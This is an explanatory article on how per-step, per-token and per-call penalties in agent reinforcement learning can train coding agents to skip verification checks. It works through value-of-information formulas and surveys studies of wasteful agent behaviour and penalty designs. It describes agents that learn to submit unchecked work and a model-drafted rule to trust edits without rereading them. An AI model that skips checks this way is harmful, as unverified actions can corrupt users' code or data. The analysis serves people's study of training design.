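# Step, token and tool-call penalties in agent reinforcement learning, and the checks they teach agents to skip

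## What agents are charged for, and why

In reinforcement learning, a program attempts a task many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number, and an update makes the behaviour in higher-scoring attempts more likely. Developers use this method to turn language models into agents, which here means models that work on a task over several steps by calling tools (such as a file editor, a search engine or a command line) and reading what they return. Each step consists of the model's reasoning, its tool call and the result.

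Steps take time and money, and a score that depends only on success gives an agent little reason to be brief. Developers therefore often add a cost penalty, which subtracts from the score for each step, tool call or token (a word-sized fragment of text that a language model reads or writes). The penalty is meant to reduce wasted effort, meaning steps or tokens that could be removed without changing the result or the risk of error. But it also applies to checks, which are actions an agent takes to learn whether something is true before relying on it, such as reading a file, inspecting an output or running a test. An agent can therefore reduce its penalty by skipping checks.

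### One bug, four attempts

In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recorded coding agents working on a bug in Django, a Python framework for building websites. Django's `none()` method should return an empty result, but it fails to do so when a program has combined several database queries. The bug is one of the 500 real repair jobs in SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark.

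The agent receives the bug report and a copy of the code. It looks for the relevant files, reads some of them, changes a function, runs tests, perhaps changes the function again, and submits. One complete attempt during training is called a rollout. After the agent submits, hidden tests run on its code, and the result determines the outcome reward. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an open recipe for training coding agents, gives a reward of 1 if the repair passes every test, both those that reproduce the bug and those that check that what already worked still does, and 0 otherwise.

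A reward of 1 on an easy task means little, so training systems compare attempts with one another. *ROSE* (2026), which describes a system for running such training, sets out the usual cycle: start several rollouts from the same state, run each to its end, score each with a single number, update the model's weights, and load the new weights for the next batch. A rollout's advantage is how much better it scored than its comparison group, and training makes actions with positive advantage more likely. Song and colleagues run four rollouts per task and subtract the average of the other three rewards from each reward. If two of the four attempts at the Django bug succeed, each success has an advantage of 1 − 1/3 = +2/3, and each failure has one of 0 − 2/3 = −2/3. Many methods instead subtract the mean of the whole group and then divide by the standard deviation of its rewards, which is generally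 called group normalization.

The outcome reward is a single number that applies to everything the model wrote in the rollout. A successful attempt in which the agent opened the same file six times makes the sixth opening more likely, along with the repair. A failed attempt in which the agent sensibly ran a test makes that test a little less likely. Over many rollouts, these effects should average out for behaviour that makes no difference to success. The outcome reward therefore doesn't discourage waste that has no effect on success, which is a problem for developers who want to reduce it.

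### Where the cost comes from

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on the same 500 tasks, four times each, and found that agentic coding used about a thousand times as many tokens as reasoning or chatting about code. Most of those tokens are reread, because the model receives the whole history of the task again at every step. The output of a check is therefore charged again at each later step. If an agent reads a 2,000-token file at step 5 of a 50-step attempt, rereading it over the remaining 45 steps adds 90,000 tokens. Providers charge less for repeated input than for new input, which reduces this extra cost but doesn't eliminate it. Hu and colleagues mention Uber, which reportedly went through a year's budget for AI coding in four months, and subscribers who use tens of thousands of dollars' worth of a model on a monthly plan.

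The person who wants the repair also has to wait through every step. The context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, sets a hard limit because it fills up as files and test logs accumulate. *WAR* (2026) describes agent histories that often reach tens of thousands of tokens. Song and colleagues stopped each training rollout at 150 steps, 90 minutes or a window of 108,000 tokens, whichever came first.

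Long rollouts also slow down training. *QwenGyre* (2026) notes that computing an advantage requires the rewards of the whole group, so a single straggler can delay training on all of it. Stragglers are common. *Heddle* (2026) found that the slowest rollout took more than four times as long as the median one. In *Libra* (2026), which tested a mid-sized model on a set of coding tasks, the longest tenth of the rollouts took up over half of the total rollout time. In the same paper, going from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens made rollouts take 95 times as long (2,850 seconds instead of 30), while the weight update took only 3.9 times as long. Developers can therefore do more training on the same machines by trimming the longest rollouts, whether or not the quality of the work suffers.

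None of this would justify a penalty if the extra tokens produced better repairs. Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four runs on each task from cheapest to most expensive. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off, and the most expensive runs contained many more repeated views and edits of the same file. This is a correlation, and a run may be long because it went wrong early. Still, probably little of the spending in the most expensive runs was useful. The cheapest run was not the most accurate either, so pushing the cost as low as possible could reduce accuracy.

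### Out of budget with the bug already fixed

SWE-Master provides the clearest example of waste during training. Early in reinforcement learning, about 20% of rollouts hit a limit before the agent had submitted anything, so they received a reward of 0. Song and colleagues describe agents repeatedly writing, changing and rerunning unit tests. When the team later evaluated the code these rollouts had left behind, about 24.3% of it already solved the issue. Roughly one early rollout in twenty therefore contained a working fix but received no reward.

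Song and colleagues blame underconfidence in the model, or tests the agent wrote that were stricter than the task required, but they do not count how many rollouts fit each explanation. In about three quarters of the cut-off rollouts, however, the agent had not solved the issue, so it had good reason not to submit, even if more testing wasn't helping.

The zeros not only wasted rollouts but also lowered average reward and eventually caused training to collapse. The remedy was forced submission. When a rollout hits a limit, the system runs the hidden tests on the code as it stands and multiplies the reward by 0.5. A correct repair therefore earns 1 if the agent submits it and 0.5 if the system has to. With four rollouts per task, this penalizes late repairs most on tasks that the agent can also finish in time. If a late repair is the only success in its group, its advantage is 0.5 − 0 = +0.5,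 and training reinforces it. If the other three attempts all succeeded in time, its advantage is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and training discourages it.

This penalty is blunt, because individual steps carry no charge but an agent that runs into the limit loses half its reward. The environment also told the agent after every step how many steps remained. Rollouts grew longer during training. At evaluation, the trained model ran shell commands and replaced text in files noticeably more often than before reinforcement learning, and its success rate on the benchmark rose from 57.8% to 61.4%. Song and colleagues interpret the change as more testing and debugging. That is plausible, but their tool counts don't separate tests from other shell commands, so they are only indirect evidence about checks. The team also tried excluding cut-off rollouts from the update, as the developers of an earlier agent called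 DeepSWE had recommended, but training collapsed in their setting.

Rewarding only success seems to let rollouts grow longer. *SWE-MILE* (2026) compares four reward settings for coding agents, and steps and total length grew most in the setting with only an outcome reward. Rollouts grew under all four, mainly because the sampling method gave hard tasks more retries.

### A second look at every step

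Scrutiny can also come from outside the agent. In a preliminary experiment in *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) had a model propose five candidate actions at every step, score them, and carry out the best. This raised the share of resolved issues across the 500 tasks from 75.5% to 76.0%, at 2.32 times the cost. The half-point gain may well be noise, because the 76.0% comes from a single run and the three baseline runs varied by about 1.4 points either way. Repeated runs with three candidates per step had a success rate of 75.3%, slightly below the baseline, at 3.35 times the cost.

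Which steps were scored mattered more than how many. Scoring candidates only in the closeout phase at the end of a task, about 4% of all steps, gave 76.6% at 1.29 times the cost, again in a single run. Zou and colleagues then trained a small model to decide when a second look was worthwhile. Over repeated runs it reached 77.2% at 1.09 times the cost, excluding the cost of the small model itself. These experiments tested a judge of proposed actions, not what happens when an agent runs fewer tests of its own, so the 2.32 figure does not measure the cost of an agent's own checks.

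### A catalogue of repetition

Hu and colleagues provide the best inventory of the agent's own habits. They analysed 1,200 attempts at 300 tasks by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and by Mini-SWE-Agent, a minimal open-source agent that they paired with three different models. They found three recurring habits.

| Behaviour | What Hu and colleagues count | Share of tasks | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
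| Subsumed retrieval | Reading code that an earlier read already returned in full | 64–92% | 5.0–11.4% |
| Similar script generation | Writing a near-copy of an earlier script | 21–68% | 1.0–9.6% |
| Test re-execution | Running the same test again with no change to the repair in between | 50–83% | up to 5.4% |

Together, the three appeared in 79% to 98% of tasks, depending on the agent, and accounted for 6.9% to 22.8% of the cost. On the Django bug, Claude Code showed all three, and they made up 17.25% of its cost. For example, it ran one test module eight times with the same wrong command and got the same error each time. On another Django task, an agent ran one test suite 22 times and another test 18 times without changing its repair, until it ran out of steps and failed.

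Other entries in the catalogue are less clear. One agent ran a single test eight times within nine steps because it kept filtering the output and hiding the cause of the failure. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that such reruns can be locally reasonable, since the agent needs the failure message to decide what to do next.

Mini-SWE-Agent, running on Qwen-3.5 Plus, was working on the Django bug when, at step 40, it tried to change a function with a shell command. The command changed nothing and produced no error. At step 41 the agent reread the function, saw that it hadn't changed, and made the change another way. Step 41 is waste by the definition in the table, because the agent had already read those lines at step 29, but by any ordinary standard it was a check, and it revealed that the first edit had failed.

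Hu and colleagues then tested written rules against waste, which they put into the agents' instructions rather than into training. Each model drafted a set from analyses of its own recorded attempts. The set from Qwen-3.5 Plus recommends "trusting targeted edits succeeded unless an error is reported". The edit at step 40 failed without an error, so an agent that followed this rule would have carried on with the bug still in place. A later test might have caught the bug, if the agent still ran one. The set drafted for Claude Code avoids this mistake by requiring the agent to look at the changed region straight after every edit.

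The researchers' own seven rules are more careful, and they allow a second reading when the agent states a reason. But they also instruct an agent that is stuck on verification to submit what it has, because they hold that a correct repair without full verification is better than an exhausted budget. That is true, and SWE-Master's one rollout in twenty is an example. However, the agent does not know whether its repair is correct, which is why it was running the tests.

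These rules cut costs by 7.9% to 41.7% in six of eight settings, and success fell by more than noise in only one setting, by 1.5 percentage points. Hu and colleagues measured cost, repetition and success on the benchmark's tests, but did not count useful checks that disappeared. They also note that their success measure may miss regressions that the tests do not cover.

A penalty in training uses much less information than the detectors do. The detectors compare every reading with all earlier readings and every test with the current state of the repair, and they still classify step 41 as waste. A per-step penalty makes no comparisons, so it subtracts the same amount for the eighth run of a mistyped test command as for the reading that showed the bug was still unfixed.

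## When a check is worth its price

Take an agent that has finished its repair of the Django bug and can either submit it or run a test first. Which choice has the higher expected reward depends on five quantities:

- p, the chance that the work is wrong
- d, the chance that the check reveals the error, if there is one
- r, the chance that the agent then repairs it
- V, the reward for success
- c, the cost of checking, in the same units as the reward

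If the agent submits at once, it succeeds only if the work is already right, so its expected reward is (1 − p)V. Running the test first turns a failure into a success only if the work is wrong, the test reveals the error and the repair works, which happens with probability p·d·r. The expected reward with the test is therefore (1 − p)V + p·d·r·V − c. The test raises the expected reward when its penalty c is below the break-even penalty, p·d·r·V.

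Suppose the work is wrong one time in ten (p = 0.10), the test reveals 80% of errors (d = 0.8), the agent repairs half of the errors it finds (r = 0.5), and success gives a reward of 1. Before any penalty, running the test raises the expected reward by 0.10 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.04. If writing the test, running it and reading the result takes five steps, and each step carries a penalty of 0.01, the total penalty is 0.05. The agent's expected reward is therefore 0.90 if it skips the test and 0.89 if it runs it. Skipping is optimal even though the test reveals most errors and the penalty per step is only 1% of the reward for success.

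The formula leaves out the steps that a repair takes. If a repair takes ten steps, the agent's penalty rises by 0.10 in the 8% of cases where the test reveals an error, and the value of the test falls from 0.04 to 0.032.

At a cost of 0.05, the test pays only if p is above 0.125. Training normally lowers p, because the agent gets better at the task. Once the agent is wrong only one time in fifty, the same test is worth 0.008, which is less than the cost of a single step. A penalty that left checks profitable early in training can therefore make them unprofitable later, although nobody has changed it. (Group normalization can move the threshold as well.)

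A p of 0.10 might be an average over hard tasks, where the agent is wrong 18% of the time, and easy ones, where it is wrong 2% of the time. The test is worth 0.072 on the hard tasks and 0.008 on the easy ones, so the best policy is to test only the hard ones. An agent that can't tell them apart has to treat them all the same way, and with this penalty it does better never to test.

### Harm that the simulator leaves out

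When an agent makes a wrong repair in training, it only loses its reward, because nobody uses the code afterwards, but the same repair in deployment might corrupt a customer's records. Let H be the harm that a wrong action causes in deployment but not in training, and let H = 2, twice the reward for success. Assume also that a revealed error never causes this harm, because the agent either repairs it or doesn't act on the faulty work.

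The check now prevents H whenever it reveals an error, and it still earns V whenever the repair works. Its value is p·d·(r·V + H) = 0.08 × (0.5 + 2) = 0.20, four times the 0.05 penalty for running it. The agent trained in the simulator skips the check anyway, because skipping maximizes its reward. The optimization is working correctly, but the reward is wrong because it omits H, which makes up most of the check's value.

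The assumption that the agent holds back faulty work is a strong one. Under a pass-or-fail reward such as SWE-Master's, a wrong repair earns 0 and withholding it can't earn more, so training gives the agent no reason to hold back. If the agent submits the faulty work whenever a repair fails, the check prevents harm only when the repair succeeds, and its value drops to p·d·r·(V + H) = 0.12.

The gap is widest for errors that the agent can notice but not repair. With r = 0, the check is worth nothing in training and p·d·H = 0.16 in the world, provided the agent doesn't act once it finds the error. For example, an agent may look up which database a deletion command will act on, but have no safe way to complete the task if it is the wrong one. The lookup then helps only if it leads the agent not to run the command.

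Better simulators reduce H but are unlikely to eliminate it. In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents in two simulated environments that detect policy violations and unintended changes, which most coding benchmarks don't do. They acknowledge that their score leaves out reputational damage, downstream harm to people and delayed effects. Planted faults can raise p during training, but they don't add these harms to the reward.

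### Discounting as a charge per step

Reinforcement learning often uses a discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step before it arrives. This can discourage checks even without an explicit penalty. At 0.99 per step, a five-step check multiplies all later reward by 0.99⁵, or about 0.951. The test in the example raises the chance of success from 0.90 to 0.94, but 0.951 × 0.94 is about 0.894, so the agent does better by skipping it. If the same test took four steps, running it would be slightly better than skipping it, because 0.961 × 0.94 is about 0.903.

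The discount is close to a penalty of 0.01 per step here only because success is so likely. Each step reduces the reward that the agent can still expect by 1%, which is about 0.009 when the chance of success is 0.94 and 0.003 when it is 0.30. A discount therefore discourages checks most in tasks that the agent will probably complete, and it has no effect on the return of a failed rollout, which is already zero. If a developer removes a step penalty but leaves the discount at 0.99, each extra step still reduces the return of a successful rollout.

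### The theory behind the formula

The break-even price is a special case of the value of information, which Ronald Howard set out in *Information Value Theory* (1966). Howard considered a company that bids for a contract without knowing the lowest rival bid, and asked how much it should pay a clairvoyant to reveal that bid. Decision analysts call the most one should pay for information its "buying price", a term that *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* traces to Howard's work.

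A simple version of the bidding problem shows why uncertainty alone doesn't make a check valuable. Suppose the job will cost the company anything from 0 to 1, the lowest rival bid is anything from 0 to 2, and all values are equally likely. The best uninformed bid is 1.25, with an expected profit of 0.281. If the clairvoyant reveals the rival bid, the company can bid just below it whenever that is profitable, and expected profit doubles to 0.563. If the clairvoyant instead reveals the company's own cost, the best bid hardly changes and expected profit rises only to 0.292, a gain 1/27 as large.

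Howard's clairvoyant answers only once, but an agent can run tests and searches repeatedly, so it also has to decide when to stop. Coleman's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* describes how Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis met this problem as analysts in the US government's Statistical Research Group during the Second World War, and how it led the statistician Abraham Wald to develop sequential analysis. In Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), the experimenter responds to each observation by accepting the hypothesis, rejecting it, or taking another observation. Wald's best-known procedure, the sequential probability ratio test, tracks the ratio of the data's probability under one hypothesis to its probability under the other, and stops when the ratio crosses an upper or lower limit. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that, for two simple hypotheses, no other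 test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer observations on average.

An agent should therefore decide how many checks to run based on what they reveal, stopping early when a result is clear and continuing when results conflict. *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick, 1949) includes a penalty for taking a wrong action and another for each further sample. The theory is therefore compatible with step penalties, but it needs both penalties to be right, and a training reward that omits H misstates the penalty for a wrong action.

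*On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) treats each step of a game program's search as a decision with its own utility, so that the program can weigh further search against making a move. *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013), which dates from around 1990, applies this idea in a program that repeatedly runs whichever computation has the highest expected net benefit. When no computation has a positive expected net benefit, the program plays the best move it has found. It skips a position if no change in that position's value could change the chosen move. In eight games of Othello against a standard search that looked six moves ahead, the program won six while examining about one sixtieth as many positions. Eight games are too few to establish that it plays better, but the reduction in search is clear.

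These programs valued each computation as if it were the last, an assumption that Russell and Wefald showed to be untenable in general. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) gives an example where it fails. A known option succeeds half the time. A new option succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability, and the agent can simulate it for a fixed penalty per simulation. After one successful simulation, the new option looks better, with a 5/9 chance of success. A single further simulation is now worthless, because a success would confirm the choice and a failure would only make the two options equal. Two failures in a row, however, would be a reason to switch. An agent that can keep simulating should therefore do so if the penalty is less than about 0.0085, whereas an agent that looks only one step ahead stops however small the penalty is.

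Hay and colleagues prove that the one-step rule can stop too early but never too late, because the optimal policy continues computing whenever the rule does. The same problem arises for agents whose checks are useful only in combination, such as reading a function to learn which input might break it and then running that input. Reinforcement learning can discover the value of such a pair because the outcome reward arrives after both checks, but only if some rollouts contain both. A penalty that discourages the first check makes those rollouts rarer.

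Hay and colleagues also prove that the expected number of computations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by the penalty for one computation. In the testing example, a check that revealed every error would be worth p·r·V = 0.05, so at 0.01 per step the best policy takes at most five checking steps on average. With H included, perfect information is worth 0.25 and the limit is 25 steps. Doubling the penalty halves both limits. These limits apply only to averages. In a single case, the best policy can incur more in penalties than the decision is worth, because the results may stay close for a long time.

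Researchers have already applied this idea to training language models. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) describes a 2024 method that rewards a chain of reasoning by how much it raises the probability of the correct answer, minus a penalty for each token. As the theory recommends, models trained this way wrote shorter chains for easier problems and longer ones for harder problems. But this result is about the length of the reasoning and doesn't show how much of it was checking.

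### When an agent may also decline

The formula with H applies only when the agent would otherwise act unchecked. Under that condition, the value of a check grows without limit as the possible harm grows. With H = 2, acting unchecked is better than doing nothing (0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70, against 0). Once H exceeds 9, doing nothing is better than acting unchecked. Once H exceeds 45, doing nothing is better than acting even after the test finds no error, because the test misses one error in five.

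Wang and colleagues work out the general case for an agent that acts on stored memories. Their example is a shipping address the agent saved sixty days ago with a recorded confidence of 0.72. The agent may be about to send printed documents there, or something valuable. It can ship at once, confirm the address first, or decline. The memory is the same in both cases, but a wrong address would do more harm if the shipment is valuable.

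Their first proposition holds the memory fixed and increases the loss from a wrong shipment. The best choice is to ship when the loss is small, to check when it passes a first threshold, and to decline without checking when it passes a second. The lower threshold exists because a check is only useful if it can change the decision. If the agent would ship even after a bad result, the check is worthless, and if a bad result would only just change its mind, the benefit is smaller than the penalty for checking. The upper threshold exists because checks are imperfect. The address may be wrong even after a check confirms it, and if the loss is large enough, the agent would decline whatever the result, so it shouldn't check.

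Suppose the address is wrong with probability 0.28, declining costs 1, and the check costs 0.1 and gives the right answer 90% of the time. A confirmation lowers the chance of error from 28% to about 4%, and a contradiction raises it to about 78%. Checking is then the best choice if a wrong shipment costs between 1.7 and 20.6. Other prices and reliabilities give different ranges:

| Reliability of the check | Price of the check | Cost of a wrong shipment at which checking is best |
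|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.1 | 2.6 to 5.8 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 1.7 to 20.6 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 2.5 to 13.4 |
| 90% | 0.6 | never |
| 99% | 0.1 | 1.4 to about 220 |
| 100% | 0.1 | anything above 1.4 |

A higher penalty for checking narrows the range where a check is worthwhile from both ends and eventually closes it. A more reliable check mostly raises the upper end. With a perfect check, the range has no upper end as long as the penalty stays below 0.72, the chance that the address is right multiplied by the loss from declining.

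Pass-or-fail training falls below the low end of every row. If failure and refusal both earn 0, a wrong action loses exactly as much reward as declining, which is 1 on this scale. The agent then has no reason to decline even when it is certain to be wrong, so a check is useful only if the agent can fix the problem it finds.

Wang and colleagues built a gate on this principle, a program that decides whether to allow an agent's action, check it first or decline it. They tested it on ToolSandbox, a simulated set of phone functions such as messaging and settings, after changing some of the facts behind the agent's memories. Without any checks, 66.7% of the cases that the gate could judge ended in a harmful action. Checking everything reduced this to 23.7%, at an average cost of 1.98 per case. The gate reduced it to zero at an average cost of 1.22, a third less than a version that chose its checks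 in advance and didn't revise them after each result. The zero is less impressive because an approved action went ahead in only 44% of cases. Over the whole test, including planning mistakes that the gate doesn't cover, 7.0% of attempts still did harm.

In another test, they changed only the size of the loss and kept the action and the memories fixed. The gate checked 0% of cases at low loss, 15.8% at medium loss and 62.8% at high loss. It let no harmful action through at high loss, but at medium loss it let one through in 64.2% of cases, exactly as often as a version that ignored the size of the loss. Checking rose with each increase in loss and never fell, so the experiment supports the lower threshold better than the upper one. Researchers rarely count checks directly, as they did here. However, the gate decided when to check, so the results don't show what an agent learns under a penalty.

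During development, the gate approved only 17% of safe actions when it valued checks one step ahead. When Wang and colleagues let it consider pairs of checks, it approved all of them, and the average cost of checking rose from 0.06 to 1.21. The one-step gate's cost was lower because it declined actions it could have taken safely.

### Checks that an agent should skip

A check helps only in the cases where its result changes what the agent does next, so a check that could never do so has no value. Wang and colleagues point out an easy mistake, which is to rate a check by how far it lowers the expected loss of the planned action. Averaged over the possible results, that loss stays the same, because the results that lower it are balanced by those that raise it, so an agent that used this rating would never check anything.

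Duplicates fail for a related reason. If a test always gives the same result on the same code, a second run can't reveal an error that the first one missed, so d is 0. Most of the reruns that Hu and colleagues counted look like this. But if a test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, each run is a new observation, and Wald's theory applies.

At step 41 of the Django attempt, the agent reread lines it had tried to change since its last reading, so the step only looks like a duplicate. Such a rereading takes one step. If the edit failed, rereading almost always reveals the failure (d near 1) and usually leads to a successful repair (r near 1). At a penalty of 0.01 per step, the check is worthwhile if such edits fail silently more than about once in a hundred times.

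Unreliable checks can do damage. Suppose the test in the first example also raises a false alarm on 5% of correct repairs, and the agent breaks half of these repairs while trying to fix them. The expected loss is 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0225, more than half of the 0.04 gain from the test. In AppWorld, the second environment that Wang and colleagues used, checking everything reduced the share of attempts that did harm from 19.5% to 8.5%, but it also reduced task success from 35.5% to 11.0%. Much of the drop in task success probably came from a rule that made the agent decline whenever it could not check something.

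Agents don't reliably skip useless steps even when they recognize them. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave agents a search tool that sometimes returned only irrelevant paragraphs. When asked, the agents called these results useless 97% to 100% of the time, but most kept searching until their budget of eight actions ran out. Three small models succeeded 15% to 17% of the time when they answered after five useless results in a row, and at most 7% of the time when they continued. Searching further at that point was therefore harmful even without a penalty for each search. Stopping at the first useless result would also have been a mistake, because in some tests the tool recovered after one, two or three failures.

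Zhang and colleagues also told the agents that each call carried a penalty of 0.05 and a correct answer a reward of 1. The three small models still waited until their last action to answer. Claude Haiku 4.5, a stronger model, answered almost every question, but whether it stopped did not depend on the evidence. The agents consistently stopped in line with their own judgments only when the surrounding program forced an answer after five useless results in a row. These tests only stated the penalty in the instructions, whereas a penalty in training updates the model to make rollouts with fewer calls more likely.

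## How the penalties are written

Developers have written the penalty in many ways, and the same check can lose an agent nothing under one formula and half the reward for success under another. The test from the Django example can be used to compare them. It takes five steps and raises the chance of success from 0.90 to 0.94, which adds 0.04 to the expected reward, before any penalty, when success earns 1. Some formulas count tool calls or tokens instead of steps, so the comparison assumes that the agent makes one call and writes 300 tokens per step. The test then adds five steps, five calls and 1,500 tokens. The penalty for the test is the reward that a rollout loses because of these additions, and under most formulas it depends on how long the rollout already is.

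### A fixed price per step or token

The simplest formula is R = S − λn, where S is the outcome reward, n is the number of steps (or calls, or tokens) and λ is the penalty for each one. At λ = 0.01, running the test adds 0.05 to the penalty at any point in any task.

*Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) sets the penalty at α × L/L_max, where L is the length of the response in tokens, L_max is the longest response that the developer allows, and α is the penalty for a response of that length. If L_max is 15,000, the test adds 0.1α to the penalty and 0.04 to the reward, so it is worth running only if α is below 0.4. The paper recommends a small α so that the penalty doesn't disturb the main reward too much, but whether a check is worth running depends on how its penalty compares with the reward it adds, not with the full reward of 1.

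The same paper proposes training one model under several penalties of different strengths, each paired with its own prompt. The operator can then choose a strength by choosing a prompt, and could use the prompt for a weak penalty on risky work.

### A free allowance, then a price

A fixed-rate penalty applies from the first step, when an agent has hardly begun to read the code. Many developers instead penalize length only above a threshold. One common version comes from DAPO, a training method from 2025, and *FLOORA* (2026) gives the formula for a model that designs floor plans. The penalty is 0 up to L_max − L_cache tokens, where L_cache is the width of a window just below the maximum. It rises in a straight line through the window and stays at 1 beyond L_max. In a window of 4,000 tokens, the 1,500-token test adds 1,500/4,000 = 0.375 to the penalty. Before the window it adds nothing, so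 the penalty gives the model no reason to shorten an answer that is already well below the maximum.

At the company Nebius, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same idea to steps. A coding agent that takes n steps earns S if n is below a threshold L_thr, and otherwise

R = S − (n − L_thr) / (T_max − L_thr)

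where T_max is the largest number of steps allowed. The threshold was 10 throughout, while T_max was 40 in the first stage of training and 80 in the second. Each step after the tenth therefore cost 1/30 at first and 1/70 later, which puts the test at 0.167 and then 0.071. Both prices exceed 0.04. In the first stage, a repair that succeeded at step 40 earned 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a broken repair submitted within ten steps.

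The penalty also applies to failed rollouts, so a struggling agent can earn a higher reward by giving up. Suppose it has no working repair at step 10. In the first stage, another 15 steps would reduce its reward by 0.5, so continuing is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points. There is also a reason to penalize long failures. Golubev and colleagues report that rollouts that exceeded the context window often came from agents stuck in a loop, and they warn against dropping these rollouts from training because the agent then never learns to avoid the loop.

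Ten steps without a penalty is a small allowance. In a demonstration in the paper, an agent takes six steps to repair a sixteen-line script with one faulty function, and two of those steps run the script. The agent's written instructions are to explore the repository, reproduce the error, rerun the reproduction after the repair and make sure that the existing tests pass. In a large codebase, an agent that follows them will probably be past its tenth step before it starts checking its repair, so the reward would penalize the checks that the instructions require.

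Zhu, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *RETROAGENT*, put a ceiling on the penalty. Their agent plans how to make a molecule from chemicals that a laboratory can buy, and it repeatedly calls a prediction model that proposes reactions. For N such calls, the penalty is

δ = min(0.3, 0.02 × max(0, N − 20))

The first 20 calls carry no penalty, each further call adds 0.02, and the penalty stops growing at 35 calls. A second penalty of the same form applies to the number of reactions in the longest branch of the plan. Both penalties apply only when the agent has found a complete route.

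The example also shows that a penalty has to be judged against the other rewards. A complete route earns up to 1 and an incomplete one earns −1, so success is worth 2, and raising the success rate from 90% to 94% is worth 0.08. At 20 calls, making five more to get that gain still slightly lowers the expected reward, from 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 to 0.94 × 0.90 − 0.06 = 0.786. But even a complete route that incurs both maximum penalties earns 0.4 before small deductions for malformed calls, so an agent that can finish has little reason to fail in order to save effort.

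A developer can also use observed behaviour to decide where a penalty starts. *Lean Finder V2* (2026), which trains a model to write search queries for a library of formal mathematics, starts its penalty at 40 tokens because at least 90% of real queries are shorter, whether people or coding agents wrote them. The penalty grows to a maximum of 0.15 over the next ten tokens.

### A price set by other answers

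One threshold for all tasks ignores the fact that some tasks need more work than others. In early 2025, researchers who studied reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, began comparing each answer with other answers to the same question. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, give a wrong answer 0 and a correct one

R = 1 − α × σ(z), with z = (length − mean) / standard deviation

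The mean and standard deviation are calculated from the lengths of the correct answers to the same question, α sets the strength of the penalty, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Because α is below 1, a correct answer of any length always earns more than a wrong one. Arora and Zanette note that the report on Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a similar penalty that doesn't appear to have an adjustable strength.

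If the formula counts steps instead of tokens and the correct rollouts have a standard deviation of five steps, the test moves a rollout from the average length to one standard deviation above it, and σ rises from 0.5 to 0.731. At α = 0.2, this adds 0.046 to the penalty. For a rollout already three standard deviations above the average, five more steps add only 0.006.

The penalty for running the test changes during training even if the developer leaves α alone. As rollouts become more alike, the standard deviation of their lengths shrinks. Once it reaches one step, running the test lowers the reward by 0.099, more than twice as much as before. The average length also changes, because a relative penalty always favours rollouts that are shorter than the rest, whereas a threshold doesn't penalise any rollout below it. Suppose every rollout in the group with a five-step deviation runs the test.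 A rollout that skips it and still succeeds earns 0.046 more than one of average length, so training pushes the average down.

Arora and Zanette analyse this objective in a highly simplified setting and argue that it can shorten reasoning without reducing accuracy. They assume that the model can learn any distribution over a fixed list of responses and that the list includes at least one correct response to every question. Under these assumptions, the best policy gives the shortest correct response to each question. Such a model already has the right answer to every question stored, so it would learn nothing from a check. An agent that opens an unfamiliar codebase doesn't start with the answers stored, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

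Later formulas adjust the penalty to the difficulty of the question. In *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025), a correct answer that is one standard deviation longer than the average correct answer loses α × (1 − e^(−αδ)), where δ is the number of correct answers in the group. With α = 0.1, it loses 0.018 if two answers are correct and 0.055 if eight are. *ERR+* (2026) compares each answer with the whole group, including the wrong answers. Short answers get a bonus only if they are correct, while long answers lose reward whether they are right or wrong.

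A larger penalty on easy questions makes sense if the only harm from an error is a failed task, because a check is less likely to find an error on those questions. But the number of correct answers in a group shows only how often the agent is wrong, not how much harm an error would do in deployment.

### A price set by a target length

The person who writes the prompt can also set the length. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added the instruction to think for N tokens to each question, drew N at random between 100 and 4,000 during training, and used the reward

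R = S − α × |N − L|

with α = 0.0003 per token. Once a response has reached its target, the 1,500 tokens of the test cost 0.45. If the response would otherwise end 1,500 tokens short, the test raises the reward by 0.45 instead, but so would 1,500 tokens of padding.

In a second version, the target is a maximum, and the reward is S × clip(α(N − L) + 0.5, 0, 1), where clip keeps the value between 0 and 1. If α stays at 0.0003, a correct answer gets the full reward when it ends at least 1,667 tokens below the maximum, half the reward when it ends exactly there, and nothing when it runs 1,667 or more tokens over. Running the test does not lower the reward if the rollout still ends at least 1,667 tokens below the maximum. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), on a reasoning model from the Korean company Naver, describes training with the exact target first and the maximum afterwards,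 with values of N from 1,024 to 16,384.

A target gives the operator direct control, but the operator has to choose it before the work begins. An agent often discovers only partway through that something looks wrong and needs checking.

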